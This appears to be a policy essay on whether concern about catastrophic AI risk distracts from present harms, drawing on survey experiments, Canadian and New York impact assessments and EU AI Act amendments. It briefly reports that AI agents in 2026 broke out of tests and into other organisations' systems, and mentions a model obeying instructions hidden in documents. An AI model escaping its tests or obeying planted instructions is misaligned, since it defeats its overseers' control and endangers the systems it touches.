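In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, and more than 2,000 people signed it within days. DAIR (2023), an independent AI research institute, published a reply from the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper critical of large language models. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and thought that language like the letter's exaggerates what the systems can do. They also complained that the letter addressed none of the harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering models' outputs.

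The statement blamed longtermism, which AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* defines as the idea that far-future effects should dominate our decisions. That idea could distort an impact assessment, because an assessor who counted everyone who might ever live would rank a tiny chance of extinction above any number of wrongly refused benefits.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) make a more political argument in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They think talk of extinction makes flawed systems look all-powerful, which encourages investment and supports the idea of an arms race with China. They say it has also narrowed the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down. They also object that promises of human-level AI turn technical specialists into authorities on hospitals and schools, at the expense of nurses and parents. *Artificial Power* doesn't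 defend the existing forms either. It criticises debates about whether one application is good or bad, although AI Now helped to invent assessments of single applications in 2018.

A version of the objection concerns poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes fear of extinction as a concern of wealthy groups in the global North, and suggests that misinformation of the kind already seen in Kenya would matter more in the South.

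An official who has three days for an assessment and spends one on catastrophic risks has two left for harms to claimants. If he knows nothing about pathogens, he will probably copy a reassuring sentence from the supplier's brochure. The supplier may prefer discussing catastrophic risks to discussing error rates, which a customer can check. Claimants know how the office treats people, but they have little to contribute to a discussion of biosecurity.

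Part of the 2023 argument is out of date. In 2026, agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, so dangerous behaviour by AI systems is no longer hypothetical, although a catastrophe still is. But officials have limited time, however real the danger is.

The objection combines four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Attention to catastrophe might reduce:

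- the public's concern about present harms;
- the effort assessors put into finding them;
- the staff and money regulators spend on them;
- politicians' willingness to pass and keep laws against them.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions on one topic (AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits), except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that differences in tone would not affect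 the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

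| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that favours the objection, narrowly missed the usual significance cut-off after the correction. It didn't recur in the larger third study, where a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

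People may find ordinary harms more interesting than catastrophic ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement. If so, catastrophic risks are fairly unlikely to draw public attention away from ordinary harms.

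Hoes and Gilardi's results are much weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. A participant can rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, but an official has to divide limited time between them. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, while a minister may hear about extinction from advisers for years. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as making only the limited claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the same study as proof that catastrophic risks don't distract from immediate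 harms at all.

### How carefully do people complete the existing forms?

If officials already assessed present harms thoroughly, new questions could divert a great deal of attention from that work. Their record is mixed, and no one seems to have systematically measured how complete Canada's published forms are.

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five assessments published under the Canadian directive since April 2019. They attributed the low number to the pandemic, the exemption for older systems and perhaps departments' ignorance of the rule. They also found that the directive was unclear about when a department had to publish its assessment and did not require it to publish anything about the expert reviews. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive.

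Kaye reported for the World Privacy Forum that departments had published 22 forms by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Benoit Deshaies, an official in charge, told her that quality had improved but varied. IT staff had often completed the early forms, and he doubted that people without a background in law or human rights were well equipped to do so. The forms are still useful to outsiders. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, relies on them to learn how the department sorts his clients, and he was surprised when one included an analysis of a tool's effects by gender and age.

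Some officials give boilerplate answers even when an assessment has no speculative questions. The benefits department, for example, pasted the same paragraph about its backlog under several questions. Officials might answer a question about catastrophe just as casually, but removing such questions wouldn't make them answer the others more carefully.

New York City uses a much narrower assessment. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent "bias audit" every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The audit covers race and gender, so it can miss discrimination against disabled applicants.

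Nobody could accuse this law of distracting employers with speculation. Compliance has still been poor:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Published audits in the first six months | 19 |
| Employers with a published audit, out of 391 checked | 18 (5%) |
| Employers with the required notice to applicants, out of 391 checked | 13 (3%) |

The first figure comes from *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), and the others from *Null Compliance* (2024). A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. That discretion also makes the law hard to enforce. *Auditing Work*, which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law doesn't clearly define the tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent,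 so auditors, vendors and employers have had to settle what it means in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

New York's experience weakens the assumption that a narrow form protects the quality of the work, because the main causes of failure there were vague definitions, employers' discretion and poor access. That experience doesn't prove that extra questions would be harmless. An office that barely manages a short form may do worse with a long one, and the AI Now Institute has warned that audits already place the main burden on those with the fewest resources.

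### Who pays for the extra work?

In theory, the objection is most plausible for regulators' budgets, but there is hardly any direct evidence about them. Fry explains that regulators adopted risk-based methods, which became popular in Britain in the 1990s, to spend limited resources where the risk was greatest. If an agency put ordinary and catastrophic harms on one list and divided its staff by expected deaths, it would assign almost no one to the ordinary harms.

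In the earlier risk matrix, Harm A causes 0.5 expected deaths a year and Harm B causes 500. If an agency with 20 staff divided its time in proportion to expected deaths, it would give Harm A 0.5 ÷ 500.5, or about 0.1%, which is four to five working days a year across the whole staff. It would spend no time on discrimination that causes no deaths.

An agency shouldn't neglect present harms just because catastrophic risks are larger, since the size of a risk doesn't determine how useful the next hour of work will be. If inspectors can fix a benefits program in a week but can do almost nothing about engineered pathogens, they should fix the program. Separate budgets are a simpler way to protect work on present harms. The EU already divides the work between national authorities and the AI Office, so adding pathogen questions to deployers' fundamental rights impact assessments would give national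 authorities work that belongs to the AI Office. The two may still compete for the same few engineers.

Enforcement against present harms can be weak even when a law doesn't cover catastrophic risks, as with New York City's Local Law 144 on AI in hiring. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The audit criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and checked compliance.

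### Did catastrophe weaken the EU's rules?

In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted the amendments that postponed most high-risk duties, including the FRIA. The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, has criticised six of the changes, as EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position* reports. Three of them directly affect people trying to challenge a system:

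- Protections for recruitment, credit scoring and access to benefits will arrive later.
- Equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination, can no longer request documents directly from providers and deployers. They have to go through market surveillance authorities.
- A provider that declares its system not to be high-risk must still register it, but with less information.

The forum also objects that organisations now only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure it, and that the amendments let companies process sensitive data more widely to detect bias. It welcomes the new ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, but thinks a change that important needed its own legislative process.

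None of the six criticisms, as EPR reports them, mentions catastrophic risk. EU lawmakers blamed the delay on unfinished preparations and presented the whole package as simplification. Brennan and colleagues attribute deregulation in general to the AI industry, which they say has persuaded governments to see regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Neither explanation depends on concern about pandemics or rogue AI.

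A critic could reply that the timing fits dilution, since the rules aimed at catastrophe went ahead while those aimed at discrimination were delayed. In August 2026, when the high-risk duties would have started, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for the most capable models. But providers of those models had been under the rules for a year and already had a finished code of practice, whereas the standards for high-risk systems were late. The amendments also added a ban on a present harm. The timing alone is weak evidence that one set of rules displaced the other.

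The code of practice is better evidence of dilution, because it covers both kinds of harm but treats catastrophe more firmly, while a provider can set discrimination aside after a first look. Without the safety chapter, though, the code probably would not have had a stronger chapter on discrimination. The AI Act limits the safety chapter's duties to risks specific to the most advanced models, and much discrimination comes from older and simpler ones.

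Critics also suspect that companies encourage talk of extinction to avoid regulation of what they do now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the idea of existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention from present harms. The first step is doubtful, according to the paper, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. The paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. The remaining disagreement is whether those executives would have less influence if nobody discussed extinction, which no study has measured.

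### Causes and remedies in common

Some people worried about present harms and some worried about catastrophes want the same rules for different reasons. In its statement, DAIR criticized the letter but supported some of its proposals, including labels that distinguish synthetic media from real. DAIR also called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Those records could help investigators find out why a hiring tool favours men or whether a model learned from dangerous biological research.

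Incident reports can also help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. If a supplier had to report that its model obeyed instructions hidden in documents, a benefits agency could protect its payment records and a security agency could look for the same weakness in a power company's systems. Auditors of both kinds of risk also need access to the system itself, and New York's auditors and the outside evaluators of an advanced model face a similar problem when a company decides what they can examine.

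In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two groups could work together through what Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. For example, people could support compulsory incident reporting whether they think extinction is likely or a fantasy. One recent sign of this comes from Amba Kak, who co-wrote *Artificial Power*. In press coverage listed by the AI Now Institute in September 2026, she treated new safety warnings as a reason for stronger regulation and called for oversight that doesn't depend on the industry's permission.

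Cooperation between people who study present harms and people who study catastrophic risks has limits. An auditor should publish evidence that a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants, but not the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a virus. The work also takes different skills, and a biosecurity specialist can't replace someone who knows why disabled claimants miss deadlines. If, as Kasirzadeh argues, many smaller harms could accumulate into a collapse, both groups would have a reason to study ordinary systems, but a regulator would still have to decide how to divide this year's budget.

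### When a low score looks like reassurance

Leaving catastrophic risks off the form also carries a risk, because people may take a low score to mean that the system is safe in general. Canada officially describes Level I as "little to no impact". A minister who sees that description applied to a program built with a general-purpose model could easily conclude that somebody has checked the model, although the form has no questions about what the model can do outside the department. Kaye warns that people can misinterpret scores like these, especially where there is little guidance.

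Narrow assessments can also overlook present harms. A blind job applicant might feel reassured that a New York employer's tool has passed a bias audit, without knowing that the audit examined only race and gender. Data & Society found cases in older kinds of impact assessment where the measured impacts did not reflect the harm people actually suffered.

A published assessment could state what it left out. For example, a department could write: "Level II for effects on claimants. Nobody has assessed whether the underlying model could help someone with weapons or hacking." An employer could add that its audit did not cover disability. This would take a minute and require no specialist knowledge, so assessors could spend their time on the people the form was designed to protect. It wouldn't get the missing assessment done, and readers often ignore disclaimers, but a journalist or an opposition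 politician could ask why nobody had done it.

### How to test the remaining claims

Of the four claims, only the one about public concern has been tested experimentally, and the results mostly count against it. The evidence on assessors' effort shows that their existing work is often thin, but it doesn't show how adding catastrophic-risk questions would affect that work. The evidence on political will is circumstantial, and the claim about regulators' budgets rests almost entirely on reasoning.

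An experiment could measure assessors' effort quite cheaply. Researchers would write realistic case files about government systems and hide ten present harms in each, such as an appeal line that deaf claimants can't use or training data with few second-language applicants. Teams of officials would assess each file in a fixed time, using one of four forms:

| Form | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
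| Existing questions only | Gives the normal rate of finding harms |
| Five more questions about ordinary administration | Measures the effect of a longer form |
| Five open questions about catastrophe | Measures any further effect of the subject |
| Three factual questions, with referral to specialists | Tests a cheaper way to include catastrophe |

Graders would count the hidden harms each team found, without knowing which form the team had used. If teams using the form with questions about catastrophe found fewer than teams using the equally long ordinary form, the subject of those questions would be distracting them. If both groups found equally few, the form's length would be the problem, and the remedy would be to cut other questions.

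Each team could assess four files, one with each form, in random order. Suppose a typical team finds six of the ten harms, with a standard deviation of two, and a team's results on different files correlate at 0.5. The number of teams needed to compare two forms is 7.84 × 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ δ², where σ is the standard deviation, ρ the correlation and δ the smallest difference worth detecting. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of one harm would require 7.84 × 4 ÷ 1, or about 32 teams.

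Those teams would complete 128 assessments, almost six times as many as Canadian departments had published by August 2024. Researchers would probably need to recruit officials from several countries or use trainees. They would also have to make the work realistic, because volunteers in a study may try harder than officials with a backlog.

To measure whether a new duty shifts their budgets, regulators could record how many hours they spend on discrimination and on catastrophic risk before and after they take it on. New York's law for advanced models takes effect in January 2027, so state officials could start recording now. Researchers could then compare the change there with the change in states that have no such law. The comparison would be rough because there are so few states, and a state that regulates one kind of AI harm may also be more willing to regulate the other.

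To test whether catastrophic-risk rules divert political will from present harms, researchers could compare successive drafts of a law and interview its negotiators. They would look for cases where negotiators dropped a protection against discrimination in the same bargain that added a rule about catastrophe. The EU's code of practice would be a good place to start, because its drafts are public and many of its negotiators could still explain what they traded.
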